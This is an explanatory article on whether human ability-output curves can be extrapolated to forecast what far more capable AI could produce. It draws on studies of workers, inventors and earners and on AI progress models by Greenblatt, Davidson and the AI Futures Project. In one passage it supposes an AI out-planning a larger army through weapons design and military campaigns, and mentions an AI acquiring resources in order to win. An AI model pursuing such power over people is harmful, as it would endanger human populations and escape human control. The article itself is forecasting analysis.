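# Limits of extrapolating human ability-output curves to AI capability gaps

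## What a human ability-output curve is

An ability-output curve shows how much people in a group produce at different levels of ability. Ability means how well a person or an AI system does on a class of mental tasks, and researchers usually infer it from test scores. Output is what that ability produces, such as discoveries, working code or games won. Psychologists and economists have studied these curves among employees, conscripts, inventors and gifted children, and more able people generally produce more. Some forecasters now extend the curves past the most able human to guess what a far more able AI could achieve. The soundness of this method depends partly on how the human curves bend and where the data stop.

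### Units and shapes

Ability has no natural unit like the metre for length, so test-makers compare people with one another. They can use percentile rank, where a person at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of the group. They can also use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are; about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. IQ scores have an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so an IQ of 115 is one SD above average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one SD above average outscores about 84% of people, someone two SDs above outscores about 98%, and someone three SDs above outscores about 99.9%. Moving from two SDs to three therefore raises a person's rank by only about 2 percentage points, while the equal step from the average to one SD raises it by about 34.

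A curve is convex when each further step of ability adds more output than the step before, and it levels off when each further step adds less. Suppose a worker of average ability makes 100 units a week and a colleague one standard deviation (SD) more able makes 130. These two figures fit all three invented curves below. On the straight line, each SD adds 30 units. On the convex curve, each SD multiplies output by 1.3. On the levelling curve, each SD adds 70% as much as the one before it.

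| SDs above average | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 400 |
| Convex | 100 | 130 | 169 | 220 | 1,379 |
| Levelling off | 100 | 130 | 151 | 166 | 197 |

At two SDs, the highest and lowest figures differ by 18 units, which ordinary noise in a study of workers could hide. At ten SDs, far beyond any human score, the convex curve gives seven times the output of the levelling one, which never reaches 200. Extrapolation means using a curve fitted to observed cases to predict cases outside them, and it turns small uncertainties about the curve's bend within the data into very large ones outside it. Steepness is separate from bend, since a straight line can be steep and a convex curve can start out nearly flat.

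### What researchers have measured in people

How much workers differ in output depends on the job. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) expressed the standard deviation (SD) of employees' output as a percentage of average output and compared jobs by how much information workers must process. They corrected for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for selection, which makes them look more alike because the people in a job vary less than the people who might have filled it. After these corrections, the SD was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex jobs, and considerably larger in sales. A worker one SD above average therefore produces about one and a half times as much as a worker one SD below average in a simple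 job, and nearly three times as much in a complex one.

These large differences in output reflect all causes, including experience and effort, and tested ability accounts for only part of them. If ability and output are linearly related, with a correlation of *r*, then one extra SD of ability goes with *r* SDs more output. With *r* at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, an extra SD of ability in a complex job would go with 24% more output, not 48%. The figures from Hunter and colleagues also don't show whether the relation is curved, and they come from people in ordinary employment.

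Broad surveys of the population mostly support a straight line rather than a bend. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* combined four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Ability in youth had either a roughly linear relation with later outcomes in work, education, health and social life, or practically no relation, and nearly all the bends were too slight to matter. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a paper on adults' finances, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which only 5–6% of studies of ability and job performance showed a non-linear relation. However, samples like these include few very able people. On a bell curve, a group of 48,558 would include only about 65 people more than three SDs above average, so a bend confined to the very able could easily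 be missed.

The curve for invention looks different. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) linked European patent records to population registers covering 1.45 million Finns and, for many of the men, to scores from the Finnish military's test for conscripts. About 1.2% of the men in the data were inventors, meaning they had at least one patent. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports that about 7% of the men with the highest score on the visuospatial part of the test, a set of pattern puzzles, were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

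Some of the sevenfold difference may arise because the outcome is yes-or-no. Suppose a person must clear a high bar to get a patent, and average performance rises linearly with ability. If the bar is three SDs of performance above one group's average, about 0.1% of that group will clear it. About 2% will clear it in a group whose average is one SD higher, and about 16% in a group whose average is two SDs higher. The share of inventors then rises steeply even though average performance rises at a steady rate. The Finnish figure is also the share of people who invent, not a measure of the number or worth of their inventions.

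Upbringing matters too. Aghion and colleagues used parents' distance from the nearest university to isolate the effect of parental education, and estimated that having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by about three percentage points, on a base of 0.7%. They found broadly similar results among men with test scores. The pattern test has 40 questions, so it cannot distinguish between people who would answer them all correctly.

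American researchers got around that ceiling by giving children tests meant for much older students. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a follow-up of 259 students who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age in the 1980s and 1990s, roughly equivalent to scoring 700 or more on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, before age 13. By age 40, 9% held at least one patent, some 37% had earned doctorates and 7.5% had tenure as college professors. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed a less extreme group of 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at 13. Four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, far more than would be expected in the general population.

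Success is probably still rising with ability at the one-in-10,000 level, but the rates from these two groups do not support a precise slope. One study counted tenure at colleges in general and the other only at major research universities, and the groups differed in age at follow-up and in how the researchers chose them. On a bell curve, one in 10,000 is about 3.7 SDs above average, the highest ability level in the evidence described here. Even at that level, 91% of the students had no patent by 40.

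The best-known human curve that flattens comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory conscription test, taken at 18 or 19 (Linköping University, 2023). Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2–3%. Average ability also flattened at high levels of occupational prestige, but less strongly.

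The Swedish result is good evidence that very high pay is a poor sign of very high ability. It is much weaker evidence that the ablest people gain nothing from being abler still, though people sometimes read it that way. As Terviö points out, the study gives the average ability of people at each level of pay, not the average pay of people at each level of ability. For example, ten very able people might each earn €80,000, while among ninety people of average ability, eighty earn €40,000 and ten earn €120,000 through luck or family connections. The very able people would then earn more on average (€80,000 against about €49,000), even though everyone in the top pay bracket is of average ability.

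The flattening does not appear in Finland or Norway. Terviö repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts and found a curve almost identical to the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but it rose more steeply where the Swedish curve goes flat. The Finnish curve also steepened near the top with the axes the usual way round. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later extended the work to more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, in a paper whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners in both countries scored about one SD higher than median earners, and the slope was steepest at the top whichever variable was on the horizontal axis. Terviö considered differences in how the countries separate earnings from capital income and in how hard young men try on the test, but called the disagreement with Sweden a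 mystery.

The data from all three countries cover only men. The Swedish scores come in nine bands, each about half an SD wide except for the open-ended top and bottom bands, so every man more than about 1.75 SDs above average, roughly one in 25, gets the same score.

The shape of any of these curves depends on the units of ability. A relation that is straight when ability is measured in standard deviations bends sharply upward near the top when the same ability is measured in ranks. Pay is also an imperfect measure of output, because a salary partly reflects bargaining, family background and luck, and a scientist may receive very little of what a discovery is worth.

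### The inference from people to AI

Forecasters use such curves to argue that, because people who are slightly more able than their colleagues produce much more, an AI much more able than any person would produce vastly more. This argument assumes that people and AI systems can be placed on a single scale of ability, so that it makes sense to speak of a capability gap, the distance in ability between an AI and the people it is compared with. It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape outside the human range, the span from the least to the most able people at a task.

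Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on what AI slightly more capable than people might do, gives a reason to expect a steep curve. Any complex project breaks down into tasks, and those into smaller tasks. A weak programmer may plan twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more than two such layers, and if a doubling occurred at each of ten layers, the project would take 1,024 times as long. If this is right, ability should matter most in work that is complex, difficult and new, such as scientific research. This is consistent with the wider spread that Hunter and colleagues found in complex jobs.

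The same essay's author could not say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people in AI research. A smarter worker on an assembly line can go no faster than the line, and a smarter AI researcher still has to wait for expensive computers to finish training a model. Compounding makes a steep curve plausible for the part of a job that consists of thinking, and the size of that part varies by field.

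Whether output keeps climbing steeply with ability matters because many fears and hopes about AI concern contests. If it does, a company whose AI is somewhat more capable than its rivals' might win a market through better products and plans, even with less money, fewer customers and fewer factories. Similarly, an AI with greater mental ability than its opponents might design weapons and plan campaigns well enough to overcome a larger army with more industry behind it. If output levels off instead, the side with more soldiers, factories and raw materials keeps much of its advantage, and an AI would have to acquire such things before it could win.

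There are three main views on whether human ability-output curves can be extended to AI. The first is that they can, usually by counting an AI's lead in human standard deviations and reading off the corresponding output. The second is that returns level off near the best humans, because beyond that point the limits of the task, or of information, time and materials, matter more than further ability. The third is that the human range is too narrow to tell us much either way, because people's brains are so similar that differences among them are a poor guide to a mind far outside that range.

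## The view that human curves can be extended to AI

Forecasters who extend human curves to AI mostly want to know how fast AI will improve once AI systems do the research. These systems would start out about as capable as the best human researchers, and each generation would be more capable than the last. To estimate how much the extra ability would add to research output, forecasters need to know how output depends on ability, and most of the evidence for that comes from people.

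### The case for extension

In AI research, the gains from extra ability don't seem to shrink among people just below the level of the best humans, as we would expect if the gains stopped at that level. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that the best research scientist at an AI company appears to get much more out of the available computing power than the median one. The steep rise in earnings among the ablest Finnish and Norwegian men is consistent with this.

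The upper limit of human ability also depends on skull size, the energy a brain can use and the luck of inheritance, which have little to do with scientific work. It would therefore be a coincidence if returns to ability collapsed exactly at that limit. This is a good argument against a bend at the edge of the human range, but a much weaker argument that the curve keeps its shape for another six or ten SDs.

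Returns to ability might even increase beyond the human range. People have spent a long time finding the ideas within human reach, but an AI abler than any person could easily find undiscovered ideas that had been nearly impossible for everyone before it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, thinks this effect should be visible among people if it is real. The best person in a field can also reach ideas that no colleague can, so the gap between the best and the tenth best should be unusually large. Davidson guesses that comparing the two would raise estimates of the returns to ability.

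Leaving research ability out of a forecast does not avoid the problem. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is meant to predict when AI will automate research, not how fast progress will be afterwards. Its author warns that progress could be faster than predicted if superhuman research judgement makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. Anyone forecasting that later period has to put a number on this judgement.

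### Greenblatt's standard deviations

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, effective compute doubles. Greenblatt guesses that in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company, better software would raise effective compute about a millionfold, or six tenfold increases. He estimates that each tenfold increase yields more copies of the AI, somewhat higher speed and about 1.2 SDs of quality.

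These SDs measure how far a person's ability is from the median of their profession, assuming that ability follows a bell curve. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. Greenblatt supposes that the AI starts slightly below the best humans, by 0.5 SD in AI research and by 1 SD in other research. Six tenfold increases at 1.2 SDs each add 7.2 SDs, so the AI ends up 6.7 SDs above the best humans in AI research and 6.2 SDs above them in other research, which he rounds to about 6.

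The AI would then be about 11 SDs above the median, and its lead over the best person in the field would be larger than that person's lead over the median member. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably stops at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, so no human could reach the AI's level, however many people lived.

The figure of 1.2 comes from four comparisons whose results don't agree closely. In one, Greenblatt took the percentiles that two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached on exams written for people, and converted them to SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 SD on the quantitative part of the GRE (a test for applicants to graduate school), 1.2 SDs on the law-school entrance test, 1.4 SDs on the verbal GRE and 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam for high-school students. He puts the typical gain at around 1 SD and the difference in effective compute at a factor of 10 to 30,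 or 1 to 1.5 tenfold rises. Dividing the gain by the number of tenfold rises gives 0.7 to 1 SD per tenfold rise.

Results from coding contests are similar. On the competitive programming site Codeforces, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than their predecessor, and Greenblatt found similar steps on a mathematics competition for high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. However, he is counting compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The exam comparison counts all training compute, so a tenfold increase does not mean quite the same thing in the two cases.

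Brain size suggests a steeper slope. One SD of human brain size is about 12% of volume, and people with brains one SD larger score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 20 successive increases of 12%, which at 0.3 SD each would add 6 SDs of IQ. But training compute grows with both model size and the amount of data, so ten times the compute trains a model only about three times larger. That halves the estimate to 3 SDs, and Greenblatt's full range is 2 to 6. He gives the comparison little weight because it is itself a very long extrapolation, since nobody has a brain 20 SDs larger than average, and because part of the link between brain size and IQ may come from age or general genetic health.

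The board game Go also suggests a steeper slope. During one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rose from 2,400 to 4,000 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between players' ratings. Greenblatt equates this with going from about the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of 1.9 SDs. The rise took place between hours 15 and 40 of the run, while the total compute used grew less than threefold, which implies around 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Comparing two moments in a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and Greenblatt thinks the figure might fall to about 1 SD if the program could not search through possible moves while playing.

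Greenblatt bases his estimate mostly on comparisons between successive AI models, though the brain-size figure raises it somewhat. He describes his estimate of 1.2 SDs per tenfold rise as "a bit above 1", with huge error bars. Any error accumulates over six tenfold rises. In his calculation, a rate of 0.7 SD would put the AI about 3 SDs above the best humans in most research fields, and a rate of 4 SDs would put it 23 SDs above them.

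Greenblatt also mixes two kinds of SD by estimating gains within a profession partly from tests that much broader groups take. People in one profession usually vary less than test-takers in general, so one SD among everyone who takes the SAT could be larger than one SD among software engineers. He acknowledges the mismatch but thinks it matters less than his other sources of error.

Alternatively, Greenblatt extrapolates from how quickly AI passes through the human range. If AI took two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers, and automated research then produced five years of progress in one year, AI would cover two and a half more gaps of the same size. If the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few are 4.5 SDs above it, each gap is 3 SDs, for a total gain of 7.5 SDs. This is close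 to the 7.2 SDs from the other method, but the agreement is weak support. The two-year crossing is assumed, and the five years are the same forecast as the other method's six tenfold rises, because Greenblatt counts a year of progress as about 1.2 tenfold rises. If AI had already sped up research threefold during the crossing, and the crossing took one calendar year, the gain would be about 5 SDs.

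### Why ranks and standard deviations part ways

Greenblatt first tried a simpler measure, rank within a profession. In his rank-order model, each tenfold rise in effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th best. Once the AI is the best in the world, he extends the scale by comparing it to the best person in the profession across many imagined earths. Six tenfold rises improve rank by a factor of 64 million, so an AI that starts out as good as the 100th best person in a field ends up about as good as the best person from a million earths.

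The two models nearly match near the middle of the human range. In a profession of 2 million people, moving from 1.5 to 2.7 SDs above the median improves a person's rank about 19-fold, from roughly 134,000 to roughly 7,000. But the same 1.2 SD step from 5 SDs above the median improves rank about 1,000-fold, because people become rare very quickly at the far end of a bell curve.

Let *n* be the number of tenfold rises, and let *a* and *b* be constants. The share of people who are still better than the AI falls as 10^(−*an*) in the rank-order model and roughly as 10^(−(*bn*)²) in the SD model. Because *n* is squared in the SD model, the gap between the models widens with every tenfold rise.

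On a bell curve, the best person from a million earths would be only about 7 SDs above the median, which is 2 SDs above the best person on this earth. The SD model puts the AI 6 SDs above the best person, a level so rare that finding someone who reached it would take more than a billion trillion earths. Both scales look reasonable, but the SD model makes the AI's lead in ability three times as large, even before considering how that lead affects output.

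Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall, although he suspects it implies faster progress near the top of the human range than past AI systems made. He thinks the rank-order model is too slow beyond that range, and again uses Go as his example. A Go program built with the largest feasible training run might have a thousand to a hundred million times the effective compute of the first programs to beat the best human. With a thousand times the compute, the rank-order model would make it only as good as the best player from 8,000 earths. Greenblatt expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion earths, and perhaps from any number of earths.

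The Go example supports extending the ability scale beyond the human range. It shows less about work outside games, because winning more often at Go differs in kind from making more discoveries. A standard deviation is a unit of ability, so a forecaster still needs a curve to convert it into output.

### Research taste as an exponential curve

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes such a curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, who also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built the model to forecast when AI will automate AI research and how quickly AI will improve afterwards. They treat research as a combination of coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Better coding lets a company run its experiments faster, while an AI with twice the taste gets twice the research progress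 from the same experiments.

The modellers set the taste of the median researcher at 1. They assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Between and beyond these points taste grows exponentially:

taste = 3.7^(*s* / 3.1)

where *s* is the number of SDs above the median. Each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. This is a convex curve, and a fairly gentle one by the standards of the Finnish inventors. The modellers also assume that every tenfold rise in effective compute adds a fixed number of SDs, as Greenblatt does, and therefore multiplies an AI's taste by a fixed factor. They estimated how many SDs by looking at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of measures.

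The modellers use the same scale to define artificial superintelligence as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best human is 3 SDs above the median, the AI must be 6 SDs above the best human, or 9 above the median. They define a superintelligent AI researcher the same way, but compare the AI only with the researchers at a leading AI company.

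Under this definition, an AI's level in SDs depends on the fraction of people it would outperform if an unlimited number were drawn from the process that produced the real group. The formula for a bell curve converts that fraction into SDs. The general definition also assumes that everyone who took the SAT had trained for the profession in question, so that the size and selectiveness of the real profession do not affect the answer. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is more than 9 SDs above the median. That is about a billion times as many people as are alive today, so the definition is exact in theory, but nobody could check it against real people at that level.

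The ratio of 3.7 has a large effect on the forecast because an AI with better taste improves AI software faster, and the improved software yields an AI with still better taste. But the remaining improvements also become harder to find. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let *β* measure how quickly improvements become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the pace of research would take 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before. With the median values, 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, each doubling would take about 20% longer. In 38% of the simulations, *m* is larger than *β*, and each doubling would take less time than the one before.

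A steeper human curve raises *m*, because each SD the AI gains is then worth more. A moderate change in the estimated gap between median and top researchers could therefore turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### Turning ability into extra researchers

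In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden express increases in ability as numbers of researchers. They look at how much a small increase in ability raises productivity today, and ask how many additional researchers of ordinary ability would have the same effect.

Davidson has illustrated the method with round numbers. Suppose that making every researcher one SD more productive helps as much as tripling the number of researchers, and that tripling the number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. (The gain in pace is smaller than the gain in numbers because people working in parallel duplicate and wait for one another.) Davidson then assumes that every further SD does the same:

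| SDs added | Equivalent number of researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 | 729 times | 11 times |
| 9 | 19,683 times | 38 times |

Taken literally, the middle column is implausible. A company with 19,683 times as many ordinary researchers would run out of useful things for them to do, and Davidson accepts that no number of average people could match a super-genius who speeds progress up tenfold. The method converts quality into numbers of people and assumes that additional people keep helping without limit. Davidson argues that these two unrealistic assumptions should roughly cancel. The answer is right as long as each SD, from the first onward, makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

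The condition about later SDs is the same assumption as the exponential curve. With these round numbers, an SD corresponds to a factor of 1.5, almost the same as in the AI Futures Model, but Davidson chose the figure as an illustration and it is not a separate measurement. The AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. The choice of unit affects how easily people can judge whether the inputs are sensible, but both models depend on the same assumption about what lies above the human range.

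Davidson has also checked his calibration against a second estimate. His median settings imply that a tenfold rise in effective compute makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast. The second estimate was 2.2 times. It combined a survey in which researchers at AI companies compared median colleagues with top ones and Greenblatt's estimate of the compute needed to move between those levels. Part of the discrepancy arises because Greenblatt uses some of each tenfold rise for copies and speed, and Davidson concluded that he may have given too much weight to quality. Over six tenfold rises, a factor of 4 compounds to about 4,100 and a factor of 2.2 to about 113, so a difference of less than a factor of two in the observed range grows to a factor of 36 in the forecast.

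### Nine standard deviations above the median

The main objection to this view is that nobody has observed the exponential curve in the range where the forecasts use it. In the AI Futures Model, a top human researcher has 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median, so its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median. One critic, who had gone through the model with two of its developers, reported having no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median would really find research ideas 50 times better.

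Other curves fit the two human values equally well. The table compares three, rounding the top researcher's position to 3 SDs. Each passes through 1 at the median and 3.7 at 3 SDs. One is exponential, one is a straight line, and one is an S-curve (logistic), which starts out convex and then levels off toward a ceiling of 5.

| SDs above the median | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
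| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 50.7 |
| Straight line | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| S-curve | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Between the median and the top researcher, the curves differ by less than half a unit. Telling them apart would require measuring the value of a good researcher's judgement to within about 20%, and no study of research taste comes close to that. At 9 SDs, the exponential curve gives more than five times as much taste as the straight line and ten times as much as the S-curve. On the exponential curve, the AI would get about 14 times as much from each experiment as the best human. It would get two and a half times as much on the straight line and about a third more on the S-curve.

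The feedback from taste to better AI also depends on the shape of the curve. On the exponential curve, taste doubles every 1.6 SDs, however high it already is. On the straight line, taste takes about 4 SDs to double from 3.7 to 7.4 and about 8 more to double again. If each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of SDs, each doubling on the straight line takes a larger proportional increase in compute than the last, and any acceleration driven by taste alone soon fades.

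In reply, the modellers point to a survey of 12 respondents, which they used to check the exponential shape among humans. They compared the growth in taste per standard deviation (SD) between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the growth per SD between the median and the top researcher. A ratio of 1 would mean that an SD near the top multiplies taste by as much as an SD does on average over the upper half. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

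This is some evidence for the exponential curve within the human range. If growth means the factor by which taste multiplies, the straight line in the table would give a ratio of about 0.7 and the S-curve slightly under 0.8. But 12 people's answers are very weak evidence for distinctions this fine, and the modeller who reported the result advised taking it "with a huge grain of salt". Even a large, accurate survey would describe only researchers the respondents could know something about.

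The other reply is that the model has a ceiling, so the growth of taste slows as it approaches an assumed limit of intelligence. The modellers defend the exponential form only as a good approximation around the human range. The ceiling prevents absurd results at extreme levels of ability, but it does much less to answer the worry about 9 SDs. According to the AI Futures Project, the limits usually don't greatly affect the path to superintelligence. For that to be true, the ceiling must usually lie well above the level where the S-curve in the table is already flat. The ceiling's true position is as uncertain as the shape of the curve.

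Revisions to the model in 2026 made the curve steeper. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the expected date of fully automated coding, with Kokotajlo's median moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, that summer, changed the taste values after the AI Futures Project saw early results from P-Zero Research's test of AI research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. He also raised, by about a tenth, his estimate of how fast AI gains taste as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo kept a ratio of 4, and Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, chose 4.35.

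These small disagreements about human researchers grow when extrapolated along an exponential curve. At 9 SDs, a ratio of 4 puts taste at 64 times the median and a ratio of 4.35 puts it at 82 times, compared with about 51 for the original 3.7. Separately, the same update made very fast progress less likely because the modellers now account for the time needed to train a new AI before a software improvement takes effect. The update lists no change to the shape of the taste curve.

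A taste curve for AI research might not hold in other fields either. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the "marginal returns to intelligence" in areas from cancer treatment to software design. The effect of AI in each area depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The same gain in ability could therefore matter a great deal in software but little in a field where progress depends on slow clinical trials.

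To imagine an AI 6 SDs above the best human, Greenblatt suggests looking at the gap between a fairly good professional, at about 2 SDs, and the best one, then extending the trend, though he is cautious about this last step. Where returns are large near the top of the human range, as they seem to be in AI research, he doesn't expect them to shrink immediately beyond it. But 6 SDs is more than the distance from the median to the best person, and he considers it plausible that returns fall off sharply just beyond the human range, with no sign of this among people. Researchers also lack good measures of variation within the human range, so the trend itself is uncertain.

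He does not think that a flat curve in one domain would necessarily hold an AI back, because an AI usually has several routes to a goal. If more ability stops helping with one route, the AI can try another. For instance, an AI that could gain little from better experiments might gain more from better theory or simulation. This is a reasonable point about goals that can be reached in many ways, for which the steepest curve that still leads to the goal matters more than the flattest curve in the field. It does not apply where every route depends on the same slow experiment or scarce material.

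## The view that returns level off near the best humans

Critics give three independent reasons to expect output to level off near the ability of the best humans, whereas forecasters who extend human curves to AI assume it keeps rising well beyond that point. François Chollet thinks intelligence has a maximum and that able people are already close to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chance affects many real tasks so much that nobody can do much better than trained people do. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman observe that the most intelligent people do not run companies or countries, and infer that more intelligence would add little to running them.

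### A maximum for intelligence

Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts on his blog, Noahpinion. An engine's efficiency is also such a ratio, because the share of the fuel's energy that becomes motion can't exceed 100%. Chollet thinks people wrongly picture intelligence as something like height, which could always be greater, and so imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. Chollet himself compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

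Chollet places smart individuals a little below the bound. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from outside tools.

If he is right, no AI could be 6 SDs above the best human, so a forecast that assumes one is wrong whatever output curve it uses. However, the posts Smith quotes offer an image of the bound without estimating how close people are to it. The conclusion also depends heavily on how ability is defined. If ability means how well a system does on mental tasks, it includes speed and memory, and an AI could be far more able than any person without converting information more efficiently.

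A ceiling on a ratio, such as accuracy, does not guarantee a ceiling on output. A reasoner who gets each step of a long argument right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 690 steps. The second reasoner's accuracy is less than one percentage point higher and close to the ceiling, but it can complete arguments ten times as long with the same chance of success. The gain is smaller in work where someone can catch and correct errors along the way.

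Smith had suggested a similar idea a year before Chollet, but only for certain tasks. People may be close to the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data, forming judgements from them and putting them into words. Smith writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch. An AI might surpass Tao at mathematics but never give much better advice about lunch than a thoughtful person.

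The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* reaches a related conclusion by questioning the usual evidence for a wide range of possible intelligence. It argues that language may explain much of why people have sent things into space and chimpanzees have not, so the difference is weaker evidence that a better brain brings enormous returns. Language lets people exchange complex ideas and build up knowledge over generations. Perhaps people are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and language accounts for most of the rest. Language would then be a single large gain that more intelligence could not repeat. The post also suggests that the brain's methods may be close to the best any computer could use for most mental tasks, in which case the future holds "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

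One reader objected that people are clearly far from the best possible at AI research, because the task is too new for evolution to have shaped them for it. A 2000 paper in *Nature* described the benefits of ReLU, a simple function for artificial neurons. The field ignored it for about a decade, rediscovered it around 2010 and had adopted it almost everywhere by 2015. The author replied that even an ideal reasoner would miss things that seem obvious in hindsight. Finding the simplest explanation for a large body of data takes an impractical amount of computation, so every reasoner has to skim most of what it reads. This reasonably defends the possibility of a nearby limit, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The author labels the post free speculation and accepts that AI would still gain a great deal from speed and copying.

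### Irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the nature of many tasks limits how far AI can outperform people. They accept that AI can far surpass people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like that. In many others, chance makes some error unavoidable, which limits accuracy, and they believe that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own interests.

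Irreducible error is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor. Forecasters often measure error by writing a forecast as a number from 0 to 1, subtracting it from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't, and squaring the result. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecast of 70% is off by 0.3 when the event happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't, so its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other forecast does better. In general, for a true chance *p* and a forecast *q*:

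expected squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Skill can shrink only the second term. A forecast of 50% has an expected error of 0.25, and a forecast of 60% has one of 0.22. Moving from 50% to 60% therefore removes three quarters of the avoidable error, and a perfect forecaster could remove only another 0.01. Returns to skill level off here although the forecast is still ten percentage points from the true probability.

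The amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) distinguishes error due to real randomness from error due to ignorance, and argues that better measurement and better models can reduce some of what researchers call irreducible. For example, suppose half of the 70% events actually have a 95% chance of happening and the other half have a 45% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart has an expected error of about 0.15, compared with the supposed minimum of 0.21. An AI might find such a distinction in data that people already have, or it might need data that nobody has collected.

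More intelligence helps much less in the second case. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but doesn't produce new facts. He thinks this ability is close to godlike in code and mathematics, where the gaps are regular and people can check the answers, but that most important matters depend on complex systems that behave less regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in a guide to their essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

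Chaotic systems are the clearest case, because small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. It then grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so measuring the present a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days of useful forecasts, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues on such grounds that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be, since good decisions depend on predicting their results.

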